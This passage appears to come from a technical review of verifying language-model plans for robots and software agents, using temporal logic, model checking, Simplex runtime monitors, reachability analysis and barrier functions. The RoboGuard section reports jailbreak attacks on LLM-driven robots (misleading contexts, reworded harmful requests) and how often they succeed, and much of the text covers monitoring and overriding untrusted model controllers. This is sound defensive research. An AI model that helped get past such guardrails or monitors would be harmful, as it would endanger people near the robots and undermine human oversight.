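| G p | p is true at every step from now on |
| F p | p is true now or at some later step |
| X p | p is true at the next step |
| p U q (until) | q becomes true at some step, and p is true at every step before that |
| p W q (weak until) | The same, except that q may never become true, in which case p stays true throughout |

Let enter_bay be true at the step where the robot enters the bay, and forklift_parked at the step where it receives the confirmation. With ¬ for "not", the loading-bay rule is

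¬enter_bay W forklift_parked

or "not enter_bay, weakly until forklift_parked". The ordinary until would be too strict. A plan to sweep the corridor and recharge never asks about the forklift, so it would fail, although it never goes near the bay.

Small differences between formulas matter. One of the templates in *VeriPlan* expresses the rule that nobody may cook the meatballs until the ingredients are mixed. It reads

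G (¬brownMeatballs U mixingMeatballIngredients)

The G operator applies the condition again at every step. A cook who mixes the ingredients at step 1 and browns the meatballs at step 2 violates the formula, because at step 2 the formula again requires mixing before browning. The formula works as intended only if "mixing" stays true once it has happened.

The loading-bay rule has no G in front, so it has the opposite limitation: after the first confirmation it never restricts the robot again, even if the robot leaves and the forklift starts moving. To require a new confirmation for every visit, the engineers could add

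G (leave_bay → (¬enter_bay W forklift_parked))

where → means "if … then". Here the G is right, because the condition should start afresh each time the robot leaves.

### Running a plan through the rule

A program can turn a temporal formula into an automaton, a small machine with a fixed set of states that reads the plan one step at a time. The loading-bay rule needs three states. This table gives the next state for each combination of current state and step:

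| Current state | "Enter bay" | "Confirm parked" | Any other step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconfirmed (start) | Violated | Confirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Confirmed | Confirmed | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

Suppose a worker asks for a crate from the bay, and the language model proposes five steps: go to corridor, enter bay, confirm parked, pick, deliver. The automaton starts in "unconfirmed" and stays there after the first step. The second step moves it to "violated", so the plan fails. The confirmation at step three can't change this, because no step leads out of "violated".

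The loading-bay rule, like the rules BEAVER first handled, stays broken once a plan breaks it. *Joint Verification and Refinement of Language Models for Safety-Constrained Planning* (Yang, Ward and colleagues, 2024) calls such a rule a safety property and the opening steps that break it a bad prefix. Here the bad prefix, "go to corridor, enter bay", is also the counterexample and shows exactly where the plan went wrong.

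The repair is to swap steps two and three:

| Step | Original plan | State afterwards | Repaired plan | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Go to corridor | Unconfirmed | Go to corridor | Unconfirmed |
| 2 | Enter bay | Violated | Confirm parked | Confirmed |
| 3 | Confirm parked | Violated | Enter bay | Confirmed |
| 4 | Pick | Violated | Pick | Confirmed |
| 5 | Deliver | Violated | Deliver | Confirmed |

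The repaired plan passes the loading-bay rule, but it must be checked against every other rule again because a repair can break something that was right before. Deleting "enter bay" would also satisfy the loading-bay rule, but the robot would then try to pick up the crate without entering the bay. That plan would violate a second rule, ¬pick W enter_bay, which forbids picking up the crate before entering the bay.

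For a rule such as F deliver, the checker has to read to the end of the plan before it can reject it.

Checking each step takes one table lookup per rule, so the work grows in proportion to the plan's length. Checking a 1,000-step plan against 40 rules takes 40,000 lookups, which an ordinary computer finishes in a fraction of a second. Complicated formulas can produce very large automata, but engineers build each automaton only once.

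### When the surroundings can change

The five-step plan always runs in the same order. A more useful plan would branch, with the robot asking for the forklift's status, entering if the forklift is parked, and otherwise waiting. The robot's steps then depend on the forklift, so the checker has to consider everything the forklift might do.

A model checker can check a generated plan against a model of the environment. This model lists facts that can be true or false, such as "the forklift is parked", "the door is open" and "someone is in the bay". Three such facts give up to 2³, or 8, situations, and k facts give up to 2ᵏ, so twenty facts can give about a million situations and forty about a trillion. The model checker also has to combine each situation with each point the plan could have reached, and each combination is a state. Many model checkers avoid listing the states one by one, but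 the growth in their number is still the main limit on what these tools can handle.

Yang and colleagues built a checker of this kind for short robot programs written by GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model. Their software converts each program into an automaton and passes it to NuSMV, an existing model checker. The environment model allows any combination of facts to follow any other, so 20 facts would give about a trillion possible transitions, but the robots needed only one or two facts each.

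In one test, an outdoor robot had to turn right at a junction. The rule was

G (pedestrian → X ¬publish_velocity)

which means that if the robot sees a pedestrian, it must not send a speed command to its wheels at the next step. GPT-4o-mini wrote one program that stopped for a pedestrian and then drove on without looking again. The model checker found the flaw by having another pedestrian appear after the stop. When the researchers ran this program on the robot, it did drive with a pedestrian in view. Another program passed the check and also behaved safely on the road.

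In a second test, an indoor robot had to fetch a backpack and was allowed to ask for help only if a person and the backpack were both in the room. One program asked each person in turn. In the counterexample, which a tester could easily miss, the first person takes the backpack and answers "no", and the robot then asks the next person for the backpack even though it is no longer in the room.

This environment model allows any fact to change at any moment, so it includes events that could never happen in a real building. A pass is still valid because the model checker has also considered all the real events. However, a failure may be a false alarm, and the engineers would have to exclude impossible changes from the model to eliminate it.

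One way to limit the number of states is to verify short plans separately and then join them. Yang and colleagues offer a theorem that the joined plan is safe if each part is safe and the transition between them can't complete a bad prefix. The second condition is necessary because one plan might end just as the robot sees a pedestrian, and the next might begin by driving off. The joined plan would then break the pedestrian rule even though each part obeys it.

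Even with that condition, the theorem doesn't hold for every safety property. For example, if the rule is "ask for help at most once", two plans that each ask once in the middle both obey it, and nothing goes wrong at the transition, but the joined plan asks twice. The published proof doesn't account for what the first plan has already done. The theorem does hold for rules that relate one step to the next, which include all the rules in the experiments. It also holds for the loading-bay rule, because a plan that obeys that rule on its own never enters without its own confirmation.

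### Branches with numbers in them

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) checks plans for agents that handle airline bookings, shop orders and office files. It hasn't been tried on physical machines. Each plan is a graph rather than a list of steps, with stages as nodes and tool calls as arrows. Some tool calls have conditions, which aren't always simple yes-or-no facts.

In one example, a plan cancels a flight reservation if the customer booked it within the last 24 hours. Soteria can't try every possible number of hours, so it describes the possible values at each stage with a logical formula and gives the resulting questions to Dafny, an automated program verifier. At the branch, the number of hours since booking is either at most 24 or more than 24. These conditions cover every number, so the plan can't get stuck there.

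Dafny also checks that each tool receives acceptable inputs and that every path through the plan obeys the airline's policies. The example plan fails because the policy requires the agent to confirm that the customer hasn't already flown any part of the trip, but the plan goes straight from checking the booking time to cancelling. Dafny finds this error before the agent calls any tool.

Soteria turns standard procedures, such as cancelling a booking, into sub-plans with contracts like those engineers use for ordinary functions. Dafny verifies each sub-plan once, and larger plans can then rely on its contract. On the airline tasks, this reduced the typical plan from 11 stages to 8. With sub-plans, 65 of 68 attempts to obtain a verified plan succeeded within the permitted number of tries, compared with 38 of 60 without them.

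The method requires that the contracts correctly describe what the tools do and that a plan never loop back to an earlier stage. A warehouse plan with the instruction "otherwise wait and ask again" would therefore need a fixed maximum number of attempts.

### Several machines at once

When more than one machine carries out a plan, the plan may not determine the order of events, even if it has no branches. *From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in a planner for groups of trucks, drones, cranes and robot arms.

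In the main example, two trucks drive to their destinations in parallel, and an arm then unloads them. A language model writes the plan as a tree of tasks, some in sequence and others in parallel. It also writes rules, such as "the arm may begin unloading truck 1 only after truck 1 has arrived". The checker then looks for contradictions between the plan and the rules.

Ten parallel tasks could finish in 3.6 million different orders. The checker avoids going through them all by marking each part of a rule "true" or "false" at each event only if the plan determines which it is, and "unknown" otherwise. If the plan starts driving and unloading at the same moment, the rule about truck 1 is "false", because unloading begins before the drive can have ended. If a rule depends on which of two parallel tasks finishes first, it is "unknown". The work grows in proportion to the size of the rule times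 the size of the event graph.

Dai and colleagues prove that when the checker marks a rule false, the plan conflicts with that rule whatever the timing. They call the checker sound on this basis, but the proof only protects against false alarms. A plan can still go ahead when the checker marks a rule "unknown", so passing this check doesn't prove that the plan is safe. The checker also ignores distances and deadlines.

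Another program then uses mathematical models of how each machine moves to search for exact movements that satisfy the rules. The rules are now written in signal temporal logic, which adds measurements and times. For example, the trucks must always stay at least 1 metre apart and must arrive within 20 seconds.

The trucks travel at 1 metre per second between the corners of a square with 10-metre sides, and their direct routes cross in the middle. They would reach the crossing together, so the search fails. The language model then sends truck 2 on a detour of about 37 metres, which avoids the collision but misses the deadline. On its third attempt, it sends both trucks along the sides of the square. Each route is 20 metres long, and the trucks stay about 7 metres apart.

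That solution meets every requirement in the model, but each truck needs exactly 20 seconds, so a real truck that slowed down at all would be late. The search produces one acceptable set of movements but doesn't prove that the trucks will stay within the rules if they deviate from it.

### Who writes the formal version?

The checks described so far need a precise plan and precise rules. Users usually have neither, so several systems use a language model to translate ordinary text into a precise form.

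In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025), Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues tested this on a simplified version of PlanBench, a collection of planning problems. They gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 plans in plain English, each with its starting situation and goal. Each model had to write a formal description of the plan for NuSMV and a formula of the form `F goal`, which means that the plan eventually reaches its goal.

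The formal description has a true-or-false variable for each fact, such as whether one object is on top of another, and a counter that keeps the actions in order. Each action has conditions that must hold beforehand and effects that change the variables. NuSMV can then look for a counterexample of k steps by solving one large formula, which combines these requirements:

- s₀ is a permitted starting state
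- each of the states s₁ to sₖ can follow the one before it
- the sequence s₀, s₁, …, sₖ breaks the rule

Searching for a counterexample of at most k steps is a satisfiability problem, like the 3-SAT formulas in the verification competition, and any solution is a counterexample. The method is called bounded model checking because it searches only up to k steps, so it can miss longer counterexamples. If a plan stops after five steps, a bound that covers all five is enough.

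The researchers compared the formal check with asking the language model whether the plan was valid. In this table, "no answer" means that NuSMV could not use the formal description because it contained an error.

| Language model | Method | No answer | Correct, among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Formal check | 34.6% | 52.1% |
| GPT-4o | Direct judgement | 0% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5 | Formal check | 6.9% | 95.9% |
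| GPT-5 | Direct judgement | 0% | 99.6% |

Formal checking made the results worse for both models. If a missing answer counts as a mistake, the formal check judged roughly 89% of the plans correctly with GPT-5 and 34% with GPT-4o. With GPT-5, it also took about three times as long as direct judgement.

Ramani and colleagues argue that the formal check is still worthwhile because direct judgement offers no guarantee. But NuSMV's guarantee covers only the description that GPT-5 wrote, and the researchers found cases where this description passed without fully matching the original plan. When a language model translates both the plan and the goal, the user has no guarantee about the original text either. These results are a good reason to have the model write its plan in a fixed format from the start, so that no translation is needed.

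Someone has to write the rules that a plan is checked against, and people can review those rules in advance. In *VeriPlan*, GPT-4 extracts rules from the user's request, fits them into templates and translates them into temporal logic. It then translates the formulas back into ordinary language, and the system uses only the rules the user ticks. The user can set a slider to make each rule strict or flexible. A plan is valid only if it satisfies every strict rule, while breaking a flexible rule triggers a warning.

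Twelve people tried VeriPlan with and without its main features on tasks such as scheduling a week or cooking several dishes at once. They rated the plans' quality, the system's usability and their own satisfaction higher with the full system. The group was small, and its ratings don't measure how many plans were correct. A user who ticks a rule approves its English wording rather than the formula, so a mistake like the one in the meatball template could go unnoticed.

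Soteria's rules took more expert work. A language model drafted them, and the researchers then compared the draft with the written policies clause by clause. This took a few hours for each of the three sets of tasks and produced 98 rules in total. The effort is easier to justify when the same rules apply to every plan.

### Sending the counterexample back

If a plan is rejected, the software can send the counterexample to the language model, request a new plan and check that one too. This repeats until a plan passes or the software stops requesting new ones.

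*Neuro Symbolic Reasoning for Planning* (Jha, Jha and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version of this check that used toy blocks. The language model planned how to rearrange stacks by moving one block at a time, and Z3 checked each plan. Z3 is an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together.

In one problem, the fifth step of the model's plan was to pick up block 2 from the table, but block 2 was on top of block 3. The software sent back the first five steps with a message that any plan that began with them was incorrect. On its next attempt, the model first lifted block 2 off block 3, and the new plan passed.

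GPT-4 solved 19 of 20 problems with three blocks, but only 2 of 20 at the largest size reported (the text gives 10 blocks, but elsewhere describes tests with at most 6). Language models have improved greatly since then, so these results are mainly of historical interest. There is still reason to separate generating a plan from checking it, because finding a plan means searching through many possible sequences, while checking one means following a single sequence.

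More informative feedback helps language models produce correct plans. Dai and colleagues tested three models on 28 missions, with five runs of each. In the full version, the software reports which rule failed and which machines and tasks were involved. Each of the other versions removes something. The table gives the share of runs whose movements satisfied the user's original request.

| Language model | Full version | Only told that an error occurred | No replanning after a failed search | No check of the plan against the rules |
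|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.9% | 63.6% | 54.3% | 73.6% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 81.4% | 58.6% | 50.0% | 78.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 76.4% | 65.0% | 42.1% | 73.6% |

Letting GPT-5 retry without an explanation raised its success rate by about 9 percentage points, and adding the explanation raised it by another 24. The explanation made the most difference for Qwen3.7-Plus on the missions with trucks and an arm. The model succeeded in 95% of runs when it received full reports of problems, such as trucks colliding in the middle of the square, and in none when told only that something had gone wrong.

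The benefit wasn't universal, since DeepSeek-V4-Flash did slightly better with bare error messages on two of the seven groups of missions. Repairs also take time. Successful runs with GPT-5 averaged 314 seconds with the full version and 184 seconds without replanning, so this method suits missions prepared in advance better than decisions a machine must make at once.

A plan can also pass the check because the model dropped part of the request. For instance, after a report of a collision, some models had the trucks drive one after the other, although the user had asked them to drive in parallel.

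### Why the loop may not end

The repair loop comes from counterexample-guided synthesis, in which the program that proposes solutions usually has to respect every earlier counterexample. If there are finitely many candidates and each counterexample excludes at least one, the loop must end. A language model isn't guaranteed to respect earlier counterexamples, so its loop may not end. It can repeat a rejected plan, or fix a violation of one rule by breaking another and then switch back on the next attempt.

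The software could block exact repeats of a plan, but that wouldn't help much, because with ten possible actions at each step there are 10²⁰ plans of 20 steps. The rules may also be impossible to satisfy together. If the crate must arrive by 9:00 but the forklift will be working in the bay until 9:30, no plan can meet them all.

Designers therefore limit the number of attempts. *VeriPlan* allows three before asking the user to change the rules. Dai and colleagues' system allows up to three rounds of planning, each with at most three drafts of the plan and four attempts to fill in the details, and then reports failure. Soteria allows eight retries and then continues with the plan that passed the most checks, relying on another safeguard during execution. For a robot that can safely stand still, the simplest response to failure is to stay still and call a person.

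Extra attempts also become less useful. Without sub-plans, Soteria's first attempt passed 23.3% of the time. If every attempt had the same independent chance, about 12% of cases would still lack a verified plan after eight tries. The actual figure was 37%, because the remaining cases were harder than average. Many of their plans needed a complete redesign. With sub-plans, the remaining failures were mostly formatting errors, which are easier to correct.

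Developers can instead use the checker's results to train the language model, so that its plans need fewer repairs. Yang and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini on 100 driving plans that had passed their model checker. The training raised the probability of an acceptable plan by more than 50%, to nearly 100%, on new driving tasks for the same robot. On two different robots with other rules, the average improvement was 30%. On the driving tasks, including one good example in the request worked about as well as the training, but each new plan still needs to be checked with either method.

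### A verified plan is not yet a safe action

Checking a plan in advance protects people only if the system then follows the plan. In Soteria, a language model also carries out the plan, and it may make a different tool call from the one that was checked. To measure how often this matters, He et al. tested their system on 50 airline tasks, adding its parts one at a time. The table gives the share of tasks completed or abandoned without breaking any rule.

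| Version | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 74% | 54% |
| With plan verification | 80% | 56% |
| With verification and sub-plans | 80% | 58% |
| With a runtime monitor as well | 100% | 100% |

Verification alone made only a small difference. Some plans never passed all their checks, and the language model didn't always follow the ones that did. The full compliance came from the runtime monitor, which checks each tool call just before it takes effect.

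## How are actions checked while the machine is running?

A plan that has passed every check can become unsafe while the robot is carrying it out. The warehouse robot's plan is to confirm that the forklift is parked, enter the bay, pick up a crate and deliver it. Just after the robot confirms that the forklift is parked, the driver could climb back in and start the engine. A worker could also walk into the robot's path, or dust on a sensor could hide the edge of a shelf.

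Actions can also fail unnoticed. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When the World Is the Test Suite*, describe a gripper that closes on empty air beside the handle of a coffee pot. If the warehouse robot missed its crate in the same way, the rest of its plan would depend on a crate it wasn't carrying. Software that judges from pictures whether such an action worked is not very reliable. Li and colleagues cite a test of thirteen programs of this kind in which the best had a balanced accuracy of 0.77. (This is the average of its accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures, so guessing would give 0.5.)

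### What a runtime monitor does

A runtime monitor checks actions or states during operation and can block or replace an action. The monitor in He and colleagues' system does this for tool calls. On a robot, a monitor repeats four steps, usually several times a second:

1. It reads the current state, such as the robot's position and speed, the distance to nearby people and the latest forklift status.
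2. It predicts how the proposed action would change that state.
3. It compares the prediction with the specification.
4. It allows the action, replaces it with an acceptable one, or stops the robot.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways to intervene. Shielding rejects or changes a single action and leaves the main controller in charge, while switching hands control to a different controller. A system can use shielding for small violations and switching when, for example, sensor readings become too uncertain to rely on.

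Like a plan checker, a monitor can't detect a moving forklift that no sensor covers. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) addresses part of this problem with a safety mechanism that works on perception, the software that determines what is around the machine, instead of on the control commands.

Dantas and colleagues consider runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce rules on language-model agents. In one study they review, it reduced household agents' unsafe actions by about 65%. They note that the guarantees cover only single steps or short periods.

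### Switching to a simpler controller

Many runtime monitors are part of a Simplex architecture, which engineers first used to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) lists the architecture's three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe, a simple fallback controller, and a monitor that switches control between them.

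In the warehouse, the language model and its planning software would be the high-performance controller. The fallback controller might only brake and keep the robot still, because it doesn't need to be able to deliver crates. Engineers need to verify only the fallback controller and the monitor.

The difficult part is deciding when to switch. Suppose the robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from people. It is driving at 1.5 metres per second towards a worker standing 2 metres away, and the planner commands it to continue for half a second. That would leave it 1.25 metres from the worker, so a monitor that checks only the next state would allow the command. But a robot that brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs 1.125 metres to stop from that speed, so it would come to rest 12.5 centimetres from the worker. If it had no room to steer away, no later command could prevent the violation.

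The monitor must therefore switch while the fallback controller can still reach a safe state. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) expresses this condition by defining a command as recoverable if, whatever disturbances occur while the machine carries it out, some sequence of commands can still keep the machine safe from then on. In the example, "continue for half a second" is not recoverable.

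Their version of Simplex does not even require a verified fallback controller. At each step:

1. The main controller proposes a command.
2. The backup controller adds more commands to make a complete sequence, such as the proposed command followed by braking to a stop.
3. The monitor checks whether the whole sequence is safe, including everything that happens after it ends.
4. If it is, the monitor stores the sequence and the machine carries out its first command. If it isn't, or if the check takes too long, the machine carries out the next command from the last sequence that passed.

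A short proof shows that a safe sequence is always available. The machine starts with one in storage, and the monitor replaces it only with another safe sequence. This is true however badly both controllers perform, but it depends on a correct monitor and an accurate model of how the machine moves.

Mehmood and colleagues tried this on 15 simulated F-16 aircraft crossing a circle at the same time. When neural networks controlled the aircraft directly, two collided. With the monitor, the aircraft stayed at least 1,500 feet apart. Aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so a safe sequence can instead have them fly in circles that don't intersect. *ADMITBench* (2026), which evaluates language models that give advice in industrial plants, cites this architecture as a precedent for treating the model as untrusted.

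A recoverable command ensures that the machine can stay safe, but not that it can finish its task. In *A Safe Action Is Not Enough*, Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) study robots controlled by neural networks that turn camera images and instructions directly into movements. They call an action a safe dead end if it passes the immediate safety check but leaves the network with no chance of completing the task safely. When an alarm goes off, their software looks for better alternatives. It reduced a measure of safety violations by 1.9% to 57.5% in six test settings, with little effect on completed tasks. It can still miss a dead end that doesn't trigger the alarm.

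Simplex can also be too cautious. The monitor has to switch to the fallback controller before the machine leaves the region from which that controller has been proved able to recover. If that region is small, the main controller rarely runs. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) give a mobile robot several fallback controllers and calculate their regions for the current conditions as it drives. The robot stayed safe in tests with deliberately introduced faults.

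### How slow can a check be?

A moving robot keeps moving while it waits for a check to finish. At speed v, with a check that takes t seconds and braking at a, it needs

distance = v·t + v²/(2a)

to stop. The warehouse robot drives at 1.5 metres per second and brakes at 1 metre per second squared, so braking alone takes 1.125 metres. The last column of the table adds the distance that a person walking towards the robot at 1 metre per second would cover before it stopped.

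| Time for the check | Distance driven during the check | Total distance to stop | Gap needed if a person approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 seconds | 0.45 m | 1.575 m | 3.375 m |
| 2 seconds | 3 m | 4.125 m | 7.625 m |

These figures assume that the check starts as soon as the person appears. If the monitor reads its sensors only every 0.3 seconds and the person steps out just after a reading, the robot can travel up to another 0.45 metres before the check starts.

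With the slower check, the robot would have to see more than 4 metres ahead even when nothing else was moving, which isn't possible at many warehouse corners. To stop within 1.575 metres, it would have to slow to about 0.67 metres per second, less than half its normal speed.

A check that takes seconds, such as asking a language model to review a plan, therefore shouldn't be the last protection against a collision. It can run before the robot leaves, while the robot waits at the bay door, or while the robot drives along a stretch that has already passed the check. The check that triggers the brakes should be a simple program on the robot, so that it doesn't have to wait for a language model or a network connection. Engineers should use that program's longest possible running time in the calculation instead of the average, because a person may step out during the slowest check.

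### Predicting everywhere the robot could be

The temporal-logic rules for plans treat "enter bay" as a single step. To predict a collision, the monitor needs to consider the robot's continuous motion, and it never knows the robot's position or speed exactly. One solution is to calculate a reachable set, which contains every state the robot could be in at a given time:

Rₖ₊₁ = { f(x, uₖ) + w : x is in Rₖ and w is in W }

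Rₖ is the reachable set after k steps, uₖ is the command at step k, and f predicts the next state. W is the set of disturbances the engineers allow for, such as wheel slip. The commands pass if none of the reachable sets overlaps an obstacle.

Suppose the robot is somewhere between 0 and 0.1 metres along an aisle, and its true speed is between 1.4 and 1.6 metres per second. After one second it could be anywhere from 1.4 to 1.7 metres along, and after two seconds anywhere from 2.8 to 3.3. If a shelf blocks the aisle at 3.2 metres, a single prediction from the middle values would put the robot at 3.05 metres after two seconds, short of the shelf. The reachable set extends past the shelf, so the monitor rejects the command.

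As with bound propagation, the sets can become too wide, but the monitor only has to track a few numbers that describe the robot, and only for a few steps.

*Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis* (Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to robots driven by GPT-4o. The model received the robot's position, goal and distance readings, and returned speeds and turning rates for the next few steps. The researchers tested the method on a simulated TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, and on a physical JetRacer, a model car.

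The researchers didn't have an exact formula for f, so they recorded 600 steps of driving in an empty area, fitted an approximation to the recordings, and enlarged the reachable sets to allow for noise and errors in the approximation. If a set overlaps an obstacle, the software adjusts the speeds and turns to move the set away. If it can't find a safe adjustment in time, the robot follows its previous safe plan, which ends in a stop. The safety proof is much like the one for Black-Box Simplex.

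The TurtleBot3 had no collisions in the timing tests. Each reachability check took between 0.04 seconds, with three obstacles and three planned steps, and 0.22 seconds, with five obstacles and ten steps. OpenAI's usage limits held GPT-4o to at most 1.5 plans per second. At its top speed of 0.5 metres per second, the robot would cover 11 centimetres during the slowest check and about 33 centimetres while waiting for a new plan.

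The proof assumes that obstacles stay still, that the robot senses all of them immediately, and that the recordings are good enough to limit the approximation error. A warehouse with people in it breaks the first assumption, although Hafez and colleagues point to other reachability methods that could handle moving obstacles. In the laboratory, the JetRacer also had ten motion-capture cameras tracking its position precisely.

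*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) uses a related method, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which determines whether a robot can still avoid a forbidden set of states if it acts as well as possible from now on. A neural network estimates the answer from the robot's observations and a written instruction, such as "avoid hitting these objects", so a user could describe a new hazard in words without training a new filter. But its estimate can be wrong, so this method doesn't provide the kind of proof that Hafez and colleagues offer.

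### Limiting how fast the robot approaches danger

A control barrier function avoids calculating a whole series of future sets. It assigns each state x a number h(x) that is zero or more if the state is safe and negative if it isn't. The monitor allows only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −α·h(x)

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive number the engineers choose. When h is large, it may fall quickly. As it approaches zero, it must fall more and more slowly, and at zero it may not fall at all. A robot that starts in a safe state and always satisfies the condition therefore stays safe.

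For a robot driving towards a shelf at distance d, a suitable choice is

h = d − v²/(2a)

which is the distance that would be left after an emergency stop. If α is 1 per second and a is 1 metre per second squared, the condition limits the robot's acceleration to at most h/v − 1. At 1.5 metres per second, this gives:

| Distance to the shelf | h | What the monitor allows |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 1.875 m | Accelerating at up to 0.25 m/s² |
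| 2 m | 0.875 m | Only braking, at 0.42 m/s² or more |
| 1.125 m | 0 m | Only full braking, at 1 m/s² |

If the planner's command breaks the condition, a program called a safety filter finds the closest command that satisfies it. The robot can keep working on its task while it slows down, whereas switching to a braking controller would interrupt the task. But Jäger and colleagues note that the filter has to solve an optimisation problem while the machine is running, and that its corrections can make the commands alternate rapidly, which engineers call chattering.

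The guarantee holds only if the robot can brake as hard as h assumes. If a wet floor reduced the braking to 0.8 metres per second squared, the robot would need about 1.41 metres to stop instead of 1.125, and at the last distance in the table it would hit the shelf. The engineers would have to base h on the weakest braking they expect, and add the distance the robot covers during the check to the stopping distance.

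### The Safety Chip

Distance calculations can't enforce rules about the order of events, such as the loading-bay rule. Yang, Raman and colleagues built a monitor for such rules in *Plug in the Safety Chip* (2023). People write the rules in English, GPT-4 translates them into temporal logic, and an expert checks the translation. The software combines the formulas into one automaton. Before the robot takes an action, the monitor tests whether the automaton would accept it. If not, GPT-4 explains the violation to the planning model, which then proposes a different action.

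The monitor allows an action only if the automaton can still reach an acceptable end afterward. This condition resembles the recoverability condition in Simplex, but it depends only on the rules. For example, the automaton may still have a path to an acceptable end that the robot can't take because a door is locked.

The monitor also checks whether the robot may stop. In one task with ten rules, the robot put a book on a shelf and tried to stop. The monitor blocked this because other rules required the robot to put the mail on the office table and visit the television afterwards.

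The researchers tested the Safety Chip on 20 tasks in VirtualHome, a household simulator, with one to five rules at a time. One set of rules covered only the order in which the robot visited rooms. The other also covered objects, for example by requiring the robot to close the fridge after opening it. They then gave Spot, a four-legged robot, two tasks with up to ten rules each. The table shows the share of runs that broke no rules.

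| Version | Simulator, room rules | Simulator, room and object rules | Spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning model without the rules | 38% | 30% | Not tested |
| Rules included in the prompt | 56% | 56% | 34% |
| Safety Chip, translations not checked | 84% | 94% | Not tested |
| Safety Chip, translations checked by experts | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first row is a weak comparison, because a model that hasn't received the rules can follow them only by chance. The second row is fairer. Spot's planner followed the rules in 75% of runs when there were only a few rules, but in no runs when there were more than five.

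The 100% results are unsurprising, because a monitor that blocks every rule-breaking action is bound to score 100% if its rules are correct and its information is perfect. The simulator supplied exact information about every object, and the researchers assumed no mechanical failures in the tests on Spot. It is more useful to know that the robot still completed 98% of its tasks under the expert-checked rules, so the planner usually found an acceptable alternative when an action was blocked.

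Mistakes in the unchecked translations allowed violations and also blocked harmless actions, which reduced completed tasks to 76% with the room rules and 88% with the others. The study used a June 2023 version of GPT-4, and newer models would probably translate the rules better and follow them more reliably when the rules are given in a prompt.

In three further tests, the task contradicted the rules. The Safety Chip stopped the robot before it broke a rule, while the planners that had the rules only in their prompts tried to complete the task and broke them.

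### RoboGuard

The Safety Chip needs someone to write a rule for each situation in advance. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) introduces RoboGuard, a system meant to let a robot apply general rules in places its designers hadn't seen. It starts with three rules: respect people's privacy, don't physically harm anyone, and avoid hazardous areas.

As the robot explores, it builds a map of regions and the objects in them. GPT-4o receives the general rules, a list of the robot's possible actions and the current map, and writes specific rules in temporal logic, such as never entering a certain region. It doesn't receive the user's request, so a malicious user can't word a request to make it leave out a rule. A separate program checks the proposed plan against these rules, and the robot doesn't carry out a plan that breaks one.

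The researchers focused on deliberate misuse. They wrote 70 harmful requests and tried each in three simulated environments, both directly and with methods designed to overcome the planner's safety training. They then tried 35 harmful requests on a Clearpath Jackal, a wheeled robot. The table shows how often the attempts succeeded.

| Test | Without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, direct requests | 1.3% | 0.2% |
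| Simulation, requests in a misleading context | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| Simulation, automatically reworded requests | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Jackal, direct requests | 0% | 0% |
| Jackal, automatically reworded requests | 100% | 0% |

RoboGuard didn't block any of the ten harmless tasks in either setting. None of the 35 attempts on the Jackal succeeded, which is encouraging, but that is too few attempts to establish a very low success rate. If they had been independent random draws, we could be 95% confident only that the true rate was below about 8%. In simulation, attackers who could see and adapt to RoboGuard's internal rules and map succeeded 5.2% of the time.

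Ravichandran and colleagues prove that RoboGuard enforces whatever rules GPT-4o writes. The failures therefore came from rules that were wrong or missing, for instance when GPT-4o had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. In the simulated office building, attacks succeeded 4.3% of the time when GPT-4o reasoned step by step before writing the rules, and 12.8% of the time when it didn't.

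RoboGuard can also add rules during a task. In one test on the Jackal, the user told the robot to find a person and drive into them. The map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard let the robot explore. When the robot detected someone, GPT-4o wrote a new rule, and RoboGuard blocked the plan to approach them.

This depends on the robot detecting the person and adding them to the map, and Ravichandran and colleagues warn that a badly wrong map would make RoboGuard fail. Writing the new rule also requires a GPT-4o query that uses about 4,300 tokens. If the answer took 2 seconds, the warehouse robot would need more than 4 metres to stop. RoboGuard's rules refer to regions on a map and don't include speed or braking, and the researchers acknowledge that temporal logic may be unsuitable where the robot's motion is critical to safety. A robot that works near people would also need a fast distance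 check that can apply the brakes without waiting for GPT-4o.

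## How can a checked output still be unsafe or useless?

A checker compares a robot's plan or action with a rule, using the information it has about the surroundings. If the rule is wrong or the information is false, the checker can work as designed and still let the robot hit someone. A checker can also keep the robot safe but make it useless by blocking the actions it needs to do its task.

### When the rule is wrong

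Suppose a language model translates the loading-bay rule into temporal logic and writes

G (enter_bay → F forklift_parked)

This means that whenever the robot enters the bay, it receives the confirmation at that step or later. The formula is well formed and mentions the right events, but it accepts the faulty plan in which the robot enters at step two and asks about the forklift at step three. The checker would correctly report that this plan satisfies the formula.

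People soon notice a rule that is too strict because the robot keeps stopping for no reason, but a rule that is too loose causes no trouble until the forklift moves and the robot doesn't stop.

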